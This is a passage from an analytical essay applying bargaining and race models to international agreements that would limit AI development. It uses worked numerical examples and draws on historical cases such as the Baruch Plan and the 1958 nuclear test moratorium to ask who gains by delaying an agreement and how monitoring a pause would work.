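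Delay can also make failure more damaging to governments. Evans thought that long trade talks did this by making each government more afraid of being blamed for a collapse. In the war of attrition model, this means that failing to agree does a government more harm as time passes, and concessions become more frequent as that harm grows. The effect depends on an audience that can tell who caused the failure, and a government that has prepared its public for a breakdown may escape most of the blame.

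A summit between two leaders is a weak deadline for an AI agreement, because they can always meet again. The technology may set a stronger one. At some level of capability, a limit would come too late to help, and no legislature could extend that deadline. But nobody knows when it will arrive, so it works more like a hazard than a fixed date. Suppose that the chance to agree disappears at a rate of μ a year and leaves both sides with their costs of no agreement forever. In the model without the catastrophe, state 2's rate of concession is then (r + μ)(y + c1)/(x − y). With Fearon's numbers, a 10 percent chance each year that the opportunity closes doubles both sides' rates, as the 5 percent hazard of catastrophe did. If the two sides hold private views about how much time remains, the one that expects more can hold out longer.

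## Delaying an agreement in order to grow stronger first

The case for delaying an agreement in order to grow stronger assumes that the terms will depend on the parties' relative strength. If principal A's relative strength is rising, A can expect better terms next year than today. A should wait if the improvement is worth more to it than what it loses by waiting. A does not need its rival to tire, as it would in a war of attrition.

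The case for delay can fail at each step. Strength affects the terms only if it changes what the two sides would get without a deal, so a new data centre helps A in the talks only if it would also help A in a race. A also has to grow faster than B. If A doubles its computing power while B triples its own, A is weaker relative to B than before. Waiting also risks a catastrophe before the two sides reach a deal.

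### A worked example

Suppose that a shared limit is worth 100 to A and B together. If they sign today, they split it 50/50. In a year A will be stronger and will get 60 percent. The year without a limit wastes 5, which leaves 95 to divide, and it carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. The value of waiting to A is:

0.9 × 0.6 × 95 = 51.3

This is more than 50, so A waits. A would sign only if the chance of catastrophe were above 12.3 percent, which is slightly higher than the 11 percent a year in Gan's calculation.

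The result is sensitive to the other numbers. At a 10 percent risk, A should wait only if its future share would be above 58.5 percent. If the catastrophe would also reduce A's payoff by a further 100, beyond the loss of the agreement, A should sign at any risk above about 4.5 percent.

A's small gain is very expensive for B, whose expected payoff falls from 50 to 34.2. Together the two lose 14.5 by waiting.

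### Paying a rising rival to sign now

Because the delay is so wasteful, B can offer A a better deal now. If B offers 52 today, A gets more than the 51.3 it expects from waiting, and B keeps 48 instead of 34.2. Any offer between 51.3 and 65.8 leaves both better off than a year's delay, and where they settle depends on how well each bargains. A can therefore gain from its rising strength without actually delaying, but only if its threat to wait is credible. If the chance of catastrophe were 15 percent, waiting would be worth only about 48.5 to A, and B could safely insist on an even split.

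One obstacle to this buyout is that some limits cannot be divided. The parties can move two percent of a compute cap from B to A, but they cannot split a pause that stops both sides. B could instead compensate A with money or chips, if A values them enough. The parties could even toss a coin over something indivisible, if each trusted the other to accept a loss. Powell therefore suggests, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that indivisibility is best understood as a kind of commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them cannot bind itself to the terms.

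A buyout can also fail because the two sides disagree about who will be stronger. If A and B each expect to have 60 percent next year, each values waiting at 51.3, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. A deal is still possible if they disagree less, because both lose something by waiting. In this example, no deal is possible once the two expected shares add up to more than about 117 percent.

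Fully rational parties should find it hard to keep disagreeing that much, since each can learn from the other's refusal to settle. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon, 2007) discusses historian Geoffrey Blainey's older explanation that states overestimate their chances until they learn otherwise by fighting. Two AI developers might correct their estimates with less harm than war causes by watching each other's new models, but only if they release their best ones.

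Even if A and B agree about the future, A may be unable to commit to respecting today's terms once it is stronger. B would then concede 52 now and face a demand for 60 next year. The concession can itself prompt the new demand. In Fearon's model, a government makes repeated offers to a rebel group whose strength it does not know, and it can change the terms in every period. A weak group that accepts a modest offer reveals its weakness and gets a worse offer next time, so it refuses deals it would otherwise take. Fey and colleagues found no such second demand, but in their model the two sides settle only once. A compute cap that comes up for renewal every year is closer to Fearon's model.

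### When power shifts too fast

Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. In his model, two sides divide a stream of benefits, and either can use some form of power to impose a division, though doing so involves some loss. They can commit to this year's division but not to next year's.

For example, suppose that the benefits are worth 10 a year and that a benefit next year is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now. All the benefits together are then worth 100. A fight destroys this year's 10 and gives the winner everything that comes later, worth 90 today. A and B have an even chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 45 to each. Next year, A's chance of winning will be 80 percent, and fighting will be worth 72 to A. A will then refuse any deal that gives it less than 72, so B can expect at most 28, which is worth 25.2 today. Even if A hands over all of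 this year's benefits, B gets only 35.2 by not fighting. B therefore fights now, although both sides know everything about each other and a peaceful division would leave them more to share.

Write F for the value of fighting and d for the 0.9. Bargaining is certain to break down at some point if:

d × F(A, next year) − F(A, now) > total benefits − [F(A, now) + F(B, now)]

The left side is the shift in power towards A, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 19.8 and the surplus is 10. If A's chance of winning rose only to 65 percent, the shift would be about 7.7, and A could still offer B enough to prevent a fight.

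In this model, the declining side breaks off the talks. A follower that delays a limit to catch up may therefore provoke the leader into racing harder or sabotaging the follower's data centres while it still can. This danger does not appear in the first example, where B could only accept A's delay or pay to avoid it.

Powell acknowledges that a shift in power larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausible, since a side that is falling behind can usually divert resources to strengthening itself. His best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power lock in their policies by giving the governor a veto or by making rules harder to change. Control of a legislature can change overnight with a few seats, but sudden shifts in power between countries are harder to explain. AI could cause one if a more capable system greatly speeds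 up the development of its successor.

### Sprints before the talks

So far A's strength has risen by itself. In practice, principals choose how much to build before they negotiate, and the prospect of talks changes that choice. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, study two regions that set their own environmental policies first and negotiate over emissions later. Each region's share of the eventual agreement follows a standard bargaining formula:

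payoff = own no-deal payoff + α × (value of the deal − sum of both no-deal payoffs)

Here α is the region's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. A region gains in the talks by raising its own no-deal payoff or by lowering its rival's.

The same formula can describe a sprint by AI developers. Suppose that a limit is worth 100 to A and B together, each would get 20 without it, and they have equal bargaining power. Each then gets 50. Before the talks, either side can use resources worth 8 on a sprint that raises its own no-deal payoff by 10 and lowers the other's by 10. If only A sprints, it gets 60, or 52 after subtracting the 8 it used, and B gets 40. If both sprint, the effects on their no-deal payoffs cancel and each is left with 42. Each side does better by sprinting whatever the other does, so the prospect of an agreement leads both to sprint, and together they lose 16 before the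 talks begin.

Beccherle and Tirole identify three ways delayed climate talks produce this kind of waste. The first is the brinkmanship effect, in which a region adopts lax policies to commit itself to high pollution if the talks fail, which makes failure worse for the other region. The second is the substitution effect, in which early investment in clean equipment looks less useful to a region because its payoff depends partly on how it would fare without a deal, when it would pollute more. Third, if each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, a region can push its rival to cut back by committing to pollute more itself. Even after the agreement takes effect, all three make pollution higher than it would have been with an agreement at the start, because the polluting equipment is still there.

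Delayed talks can lead to more pollution than no talks, but only if the brinkmanship effect is strong. In Beccherle and Tirole's example of investment in green equipment, regions invest the same amount early on whether or not they expect to negotiate later, and the eventual agreement then reduces pollution. Their model also doesn't include the possibility of a catastrophe before the talks begin.

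*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reaches a related result about investment. A country that has already built wind and solar plants can cut emissions cheaply, so the others demand that it accept a tighter cap. Countries expect this and invest less before they negotiate. If the agreement is short, they soon hold back investment again ahead of the next round of bargaining. The lost investment can outweigh the benefit of lower emissions and leave every country worse off than with no agreements, especially when there are many countries, investment is expensive and the technology lasts a long time.

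If an AI developer learns to do more with less computing power, its rivals could similarly want to give it a smaller share of a compute cap. The developer would have a reason to delay or hide this work, and to overbuild the data centres that improve its position if the talks fail. Harstad's remedy is an agreement long enough for the parties to benefit from their investments before the next negotiation. That conflicts with the war of attrition model, in which longer agreements give the parties more reason to fight over terms.

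### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan would have taken effect in stages that favoured the United States. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that it would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have abandoned the plan and kept the information. *Pravda* complained that the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process.

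The Soviet Union seems to have delayed in order to grow stronger. In August 1945 Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb, and his diplomats offered a rival plan while that work continued. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that he would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect, and the American monopoly ended in 1949.

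A buyout would have been difficult, partly because the two sides disagreed so much about the future. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a war plan based on the assumption that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. They also quote General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, comparing Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Officials with that outlook saw little reason to give anything up for an early agreement. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, they considered no concessions on the core of the plan, though they disagreed among themselves about the veto.

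Some historians, however, think Stalin was never waiting for better terms. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway examines documents that show Stalin personally approving changes to the Soviet proposals, including one for permanent international inspection. Holloway warns that this attention does not mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable, since he also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, in which case the talks were deadlocked.

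Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failure as overdetermined. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like an existential threat, and much of the American support for control depended on the United States making no substantial compromise. They suggest that equal military power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The treaties that Moscow signed in 1963 and 1972, after it had built a large arsenal, are consistent with a policy of growing stronger first and agreeing later. But those treaties let both sides keep their bombs, so they are weak evidence of whether Stalin would ever have accepted a ban.

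The delay gave the Soviet Union time to build a bomb, but one historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that its programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms. Delaying also risked a preventive war, as in Powell's model, and several American generals and commentators called for one while the United States still had its monopoly. The United States did not attack, partly because the public was weary of war and Soviet forces would probably have overrun much of Europe. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since officials who underestimated the Soviet programme did not see how quickly their advantage was disappearing.

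### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The Americans were about to begin their own series. Eisenhower went ahead with it and, McDonnell reports, had the Atomic Energy Commission expand it because he might announce a pause afterwards.

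Both sides then hurried to test before the moratorium began. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than in its three previous record years combined. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes this partly to the coming moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. The Soviet Union conducted 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November, after the agreed start. Eisenhower chose to overlook the late tests.

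Even officials in the leading country disagreed about who would gain from a testing moratorium. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles accepted that the United States was ahead and that further testing would probably narrow its lead, but he still thought a moratorium without reliable controls would be a military disadvantage. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought a moratorium would help the United States because it was ahead. McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow, the weaker side, proposed a moratorium that would have preserved the American lead. Under the simplest version of the argument for growing stronger first, the weaker side should have delayed, though Moscow may have wanted the political credit.

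The end of the moratorium fits the argument better, since the Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. McDonnell puts more weight on verification and the Berlin crisis. New test data had suggested that underground explosions would be harder to detect, so the United States demanded more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) emphasizes pressure from the armed forces and weapons establishments on both sides, and notes that the alarming data turned out to be wrong. These explanations are compatible, because a military that fears hidden testing by its rival has a stronger case for resuming its own.

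The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 nuclear weapons in total in 1961 and 1962. The first American series was rushed and poorly instrumented, so it produced little useful science. A party that stays ready to resume can therefore gain an advantage when a freeze collapses, even if it obeyed every rule until then.

### Standstills and reference dates

In the first worked example, a standstill during the talks would leave A with no reason to wait, because the split would still be 50/50 in a year. The moratorium shows that a standstill is hard to arrange. Seven months passed between the Soviet proposal and the start of the freeze, and both sides rushed to carry out tests in that time. A standstill on AI training would have to start almost as soon as someone proposed it, before developers could bring forward their largest training runs.

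A freeze would also need to cover the activities that matter. In October 1959, during the nuclear testing moratorium, Eisenhower approved a series of tests with a nuclear yield below one pound of TNT. A freeze on large AI training runs would similarly leave room for work on algorithms. Fear of hidden activity can undermine a freeze even if nobody breaks it. American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated, but officials still worried that it might do so later. Beccherle and Tirole propose a narrower measure for climate talks that cannot yet produce a full treaty. Countries would at least limit the pollution permits that they sell in advance or let firms save for later. The closest equivalent for AI may be a freeze on new orders for chips and data centres, which would leave existing research alone but stop each side from strengthening its bargaining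 position.

The parties can base the terms on a past date instead of stopping growth. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified, and no later test could add a sixth. An AI agreement could similarly divide permitted compute by how much each principal had installed on a past date. In the earlier example, a principal that sprinted at the last minute would then lose 8 and gain no larger share.

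Using a past date works only if everyone expects the date to hold. If A alone sprinted, it would get 30 without a deal and B would get only 10, so A could reject the old date and demand more. Likewise, a past date cannot solve Powell's commitment problem, because a principal that has grown much stronger can reopen the terms. The parties would also have to choose the date, and each would prefer one on which it was relatively strong. If principals expect future agreements to use past dates, they have a reason to build before anyone picks a date.

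A fixed date can also keep latecomers out. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it never has. An AI agreement would also have to establish what each developer or state had on the chosen date. A nuclear explosion is hard to dispute afterwards, but past computing capacity has to be reconstructed from chip sales and power records, and it would be hard to tell from these how efficiently a developer could use its chips.

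## Who gains from delay in models of the AI race

The bargaining models discussed so far come mostly from arms control, trade and climate policy. Researchers have also modelled the AI race itself, usually as a contest between two firms or states in which reckless progress by either can ruin both. These models mostly leave out bargaining over terms, but they show what a party gains or loses by restraining itself later than its rival, and whether that depends on being ahead or behind.

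### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and one of them, the winner, eventually builds superintelligence. If the winner builds it safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of the system, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. A winner that paused never loses control, but one that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing it, which makes its safety level, s, 0.85.

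The chance of winning depends on the leader's capability advantage, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, this is 88 percent. A state that races against a paused rival gets a boost:

B = (1 − s)/σ

Here B is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, and racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^1.5, about 4.5. The follower prefers to join a paused leader if

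C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (leader's chance of winning) − 1

When the winner takes everything (W = 1), the right side is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.881 − 1, or about 3.56. The follower therefore pauses only if it thinks losing control would be at least 3.56 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Similar formulas give the other thresholds.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses and C is above | Pauses if its rival races and C is above |
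|---|---|---|
| Leader | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Follower | 3.56 | 16.4 |

If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and creates about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader raced too, it would win 88 percent of the time, but the chance of catastrophe would be 15 percent. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of a safe victory only from 75 to 62 percent, because some of the victories it gives up would have ended in catastrophe.

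Both states race when C is below 1.35, and both pause when it is above 3.56. A fourth outcome appears when the states are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal and the other numbers are unchanged, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

If C is 2, the follower gets 0.21 by racing while the leader pauses and only 0.12 if both pause, so the result is a deadlock rather than a stall. The leader could threaten to race unless the follower stops, and if both raced, the follower would get −0.20. But carrying out the threat would cut the leader's payoff from 0.51 to 0.45, so the follower has little reason to believe it. The leader's fear of catastrophe makes it willing to pause but also weakens its bargaining position.

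The follower is reluctant to pause partly because, in the model, a moratorium preserves the leader's lead all the way to superintelligence. The leader wins 88 percent of the time whether both states pause or both race. An agreement that shared the benefits would be easier for the follower to accept. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the value of C above which the follower would pause falls from 3.56 to 2.19. Doubling σ, and so the uncertainty, lowers this threshold to 1.57. The threshold rises to 5.9 if a winner that raced is assumed to have a 5 percent chance of losing control instead of 15 percent.

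Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but we cannot tell from it whether any government's C is above or below 3.56.

Other studies disagree about whether followers take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a follower does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that a player's position in the race, its opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round all influenced how safely it played. These findings came from exploratory analyses. The experiment also focused on risks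 to the individual player, so it provides little evidence about a catastrophe that would hit both sides.

### A leader that waits for its rival

The states in that model choose only once. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, two firms can change speed at any moment, so a follower can race now and slow down later. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe to build, and this level rises at a fixed speed g, below a firm's top speed of 1. Pacing means advancing at speed g. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the safe level, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability increases.

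The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safe level worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risks. Two cutoffs divide low, middle and high hazard:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

When both firms race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by the lower cutoff. If the hazard is below that cutoff, both firms do better racing than pacing, so lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down lowers the firm's growth rate by the upper cutoff, because the rival's progress continues either way. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, even this firm gains by pacing for a while, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last.

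With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader can race at once or slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing after that, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader and slowing down is worth 0.3396, so the leader races, even though both firms would do better if they paced together. The leader will slow down only if it expects the rival to join it in pacing once they are level.

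In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. Only the more capable firm's position creates danger, so the follower adds no risk by advancing while it is behind. If it slowed down earlier, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all, so the follower's late restraint helps sustain the equilibrium. The follower gains parity by delaying restraint, but once it is level, its own progress can put both firms in danger.

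The leader sometimes delays too. In another example, the leader starts above the safe level with a hazard just over the upper cutoff, and its best plan is to race a little further before pausing for the follower. If safety is very far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much growth and be exposed to disaster for too long while waiting for safety to catch up.

A follower in this model has good reason to reject an agreement that freezes both firms where they are, since it could expect to catch up with the leader without one. The leader would prefer the freeze. But if the follower expects the leader to race unless they sign an agreement, it could lose the safety that makes catching up worthwhile by refusing the freeze.

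A low discount rate favours pacing in this model, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards they would reach later in a race. In the war of attrition, patience instead prolongs the dispute over terms, which this model doesn't include.

### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh model hidden progress with a deployment lag, L, during which a firm's new capabilities are invisible to its rival and earn no profit. A firm that cheats by racing in secret builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival can respond, and keeps that lead if the rival then races at the same speed.

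Pacing is an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and at no lag if it is below the lower one. When the hazard lies between the cutoffs at every capability level, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. Lowering the hazard to 0.7 cuts the maximum by about two-thirds, to 0.20. The units are abstract, so these figures do not translate into months. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

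Hiding its capabilities also helps a party that wants to stall, because it can appear to hold back while it builds the lead that will strengthen its demands. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews earlier models of arms races. In some of these models, states keep their capabilities private to get better terms, even when secrecy makes war more likely.

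Firms may also compete to stop second if they learn late that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), neither firm starts as leader or follower, and a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. If the news arrives late, the firm that stops second gains some extra progress, so each prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

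Faster detection reduces this advantage. Once monitoring is precise enough, the average distance by which the firms overshoot the safe stopping point shrinks at least in proportion to the detection delay, under certain conditions on profits. If monitoring is very poor, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. But better monitoring does not always help if each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. A firm loses less by waiting for proof when detection is faster, so at moderate levels of trust, an improvement in detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

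Emery-Xu and colleagues find a different reason why openness can be dangerous. In their model, two states trade safety for performance in a race to a powerful military technology. States that learn their rival's capability compete less if they are far apart, but cut back on safety to win if they are close. Public information is therefore less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent if it is 10.

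Decisiveness is the inverse of σ in the model of Roussel and colleagues, so the example with σ = 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. Both models suggest that restraint is easier when a lead does not guarantee victory. They also complicate the argument for monitoring, because revealing that two rivals are almost level may lead both to take more risks if there is no limit yet. Once there is a limit, inspections that expose a secret breach support restraint.

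### The response window and the price of monitoring

Gan puts the danger of a secret breach into calendar time. A follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which is the spread of the leader's methods. Let G be the capability gap, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

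T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy, so catching up can take much longer than the follower's lag. When diffusion supplies about four times as much progress as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the lag. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

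Under a mutual pause, this catch-up time determines how long the leader has to respond if the follower secretly restarts. That time shrinks as chips accumulate, and it is 8.61 months if the restart comes a year into the pause. The visible capability gap stays the same while both sides comply, unlike in Powell's commitment problem, where a visible shift in power undermines a deal.

Monitoring therefore has to improve as the pause goes on. In the base case, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and its rival does not respond in time, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 if it stays paused while its rival advances. Write w for the response window in months and m for the monthly rate at which inspectors would find an ongoing breach. A country complies if

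m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383/w

At the start, when w is 12, monitoring has to produce findings at a rate of about 0.032 a month. Inspectors would then have only a 32 percent chance of discovering a breach in time, but the prospect of ending up in a race is bad enough to deter one. A government that wanted to prevent almost all breaches would need much more monitoring.

Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. A mutual pause raises its payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, and each unit of monitoring, m, lowers it by 27, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches this limit when the response window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time reaches that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, a treaty could still deter cheating, but only with so much monitoring that both countries would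 rather race.

| | Highest acceptable monitoring rate, per month | Shortest workable window | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.056 | 6.89 months | month 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 0.059 | 5.44 months | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 0.111 | 3.45 months | month 31.8 |

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring. The follower can still catch up as quickly as before, but the agreement can now hold with a shorter window.

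Countries will buy more monitoring if it is cheaper. The limit is 31.8 months because by then a secret follower would need the rest of the pause just to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it, not because monitoring becomes too expensive again. If monitoring cost twice as much as in the base case, the two countries could not sustain any agreement.

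These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. With a one-month delay in restarting the leader's program, cooperation in the base case ends earlier, at month 14.8. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The base case also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. If growing compute shortens that window too, the leader's temptation to cheat can end cooperation as early as month 12.4.

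### What delay before signing does to these dates

Gan's model measures time from the start of a pause, and the paper does not calculate the effect of signing later. The answers in this part are therefore inferences from the model, and they depend on what the parties do while they negotiate.

If both sides freeze their capabilities during the talks but keep adding chips, the response window shrinks as it would under a signed pause, by one month for each month of talks. Six months of talks would leave 12.9 of the original 18.9 months, or 19.5 of the 25.5 months with matched safety research. The date of 31.8 months does not shift in the same way, because it depends on when the pause is due to end. Neither side gets better terms by delaying unless the other gives way.

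If both sides keep racing instead, the window shrinks less. When they race at full speed in Gan's simulation, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, probably because the leader's accelerating progress widens the gap. An agreement could therefore still start late, and it would last about a year if its window then shrank as in the base case.

The main drawback of this delay is the risk of catastrophe. In the simulation, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and about three more months to get the rest of the way. The leader's own development carries about a 29 percent chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months, and about 65 percent in the last three if none has happened by then. A party that stalls early in this period may avoid a catastrophe, but the same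 delay near the end would be reckless.

A follower that delays an agreement to build up its own research and negotiate from a stronger position may make the agreement impossible. If it still lags by six months but diffusion supplies 61 percent of its progress instead of 81, its catch-up time at the start of a pause falls to 9.1 months and cooperation ends at month 8.0. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement is possible at the base cost of monitoring. An agreement between these two could still begin if monitoring cost half as much.

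Delay can help if the parties use it to make verification cheaper. A six-month freeze that halved the cost of monitoring would leave more time for cooperation than signing immediately at the original cost. Safety research can also make an agreement possible. The base case assumes that an open race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but in the simulation the chance is 80 percent. At that level, a leader that discovered a breach would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research under a pause, the race would be safe enough for the leader to carry out its threat, which makes cooperation possible until month 10.4. This result does not justify racing in the meantime, because it depends on six months of restraint that the agreement could not yet enforce.

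### Leader, follower or neither

Delay favours the follower most clearly when the leader will restrain itself anyway. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the follower then has a better chance of winning outright, and in the September model of Fudenberg and Koh it reaches parity. The follower loses this advantage if the leader would race until the follower signs. When C is 2, a mutual race gives the follower −0.20, well below the 0.12 it would get from a moratorium. A leader can try to press the follower to sign by slowing down only if others do, as in Amodei's proposal, but the follower has to believe that the leader would otherwise keep racing.

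The leader usually gains from an early freeze, because a freeze preserves its lead. But it can have a reason to delay if a short sprint would keep it ahead of its rival for longer. Gan's model does not by itself give either side an advantage, since both get the same payoff from a pause and both lose when cooperation becomes impossible.

Delay could favour one side in Gan's model if it changed each side's share of control in an open race. If waiting raised the follower's share from 50 to 55 percent, a mutual pause would be worth 2.68 to the follower instead of 2.5. A rough calculation, not made in the paper, suggests that the follower would gain by waiting only if the wait carried less than about a 7 percent chance of a catastrophe that left nothing. The leader's payoff from the pause would fall by the same 0.18, so the leader would have a reason to sign before the shift.

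A model with identical countries helps show how much of this depends on having a leader and a follower. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, let two equal countries choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and both pay a shared cost, c, if either accelerates. Let x be the chance that a country wins at the normal pace while its rival accelerates. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

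(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 12. If the shared cost is 8, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the cost is above 12, neither country has a reason to speed up when both are at a normal pace, but neither has a reason to slow down alone when both are accelerating. Neither country has a special advantage from delay. A cost above 12 leaves them with a problem of trust, much like the one between near-equal rivals in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

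Abraham and colleagues then let the race last for many rounds, each with some chance that the decisive technology arrives. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. With a shared cost of 8, restraint can last if caution earns at least 0.44 more per round than acceleration when the technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 4 more when the chance is 50 percent. The chance is fixed within each version of the game, so they do not model delay directly. But comparing the two versions suggests that rivals who wait until the technology is close will find restraint harder to sustain, unless they have also come to see the shared danger as greater.

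### The missing negotiation over terms

None of these models lets the parties bargain over how to divide the gains from a limit. Gan's model includes a proposal, but it covers only the amount of monitoring, and the follower can only accept or refuse it. The model also does not work out what happens if the parties renegotiate the agreement or renew it repeatedly. The other models derive the parties' choices of speed or safety directly from their payoffs. They can show when a limit is acceptable or stable, but not how long the parties will bargain before adopting it.

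Emery-Xu and colleagues defend leaving such bargaining out. They argue that a new technology may give its winner such a large and sudden advantage that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as something to divide. This is reasonable for a race that somebody wins, but less convincing for a limit that stops the race first, because the parties could divide permitted compute, access to the leader's models, and money.

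The Subversion example shows how much room for bargaining a model can leave out. When C is 2 and only the leader pauses, the leader gets 0.51 and the follower 0.21. A mutual pause gives them 0.88 and 0.12. If the leader could transfer some of its gain, any payment between about 0.09 and 0.37 would make both better off than without an agreement. Roussel and colleagues predict that this follower will race, but it might sign a moratorium if it were compensated. It might also stall by refusing to sign until it was offered a larger payment.

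Fearon's war of attrition gives a rough idea of how often haggling could outlast the period in which cooperation is possible in Gan's model. In Fearon's main example, the average standoff lasts a year. If the parties froze their capabilities but kept adding chips while they argued, that period would be 18.9 months, and about one standoff in five would last longer. The share would probably be lower if both sides could see the deadline, because the risk of losing the agreement altogether would give each a stronger reason to concede.

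## Tying AI limits to other issues

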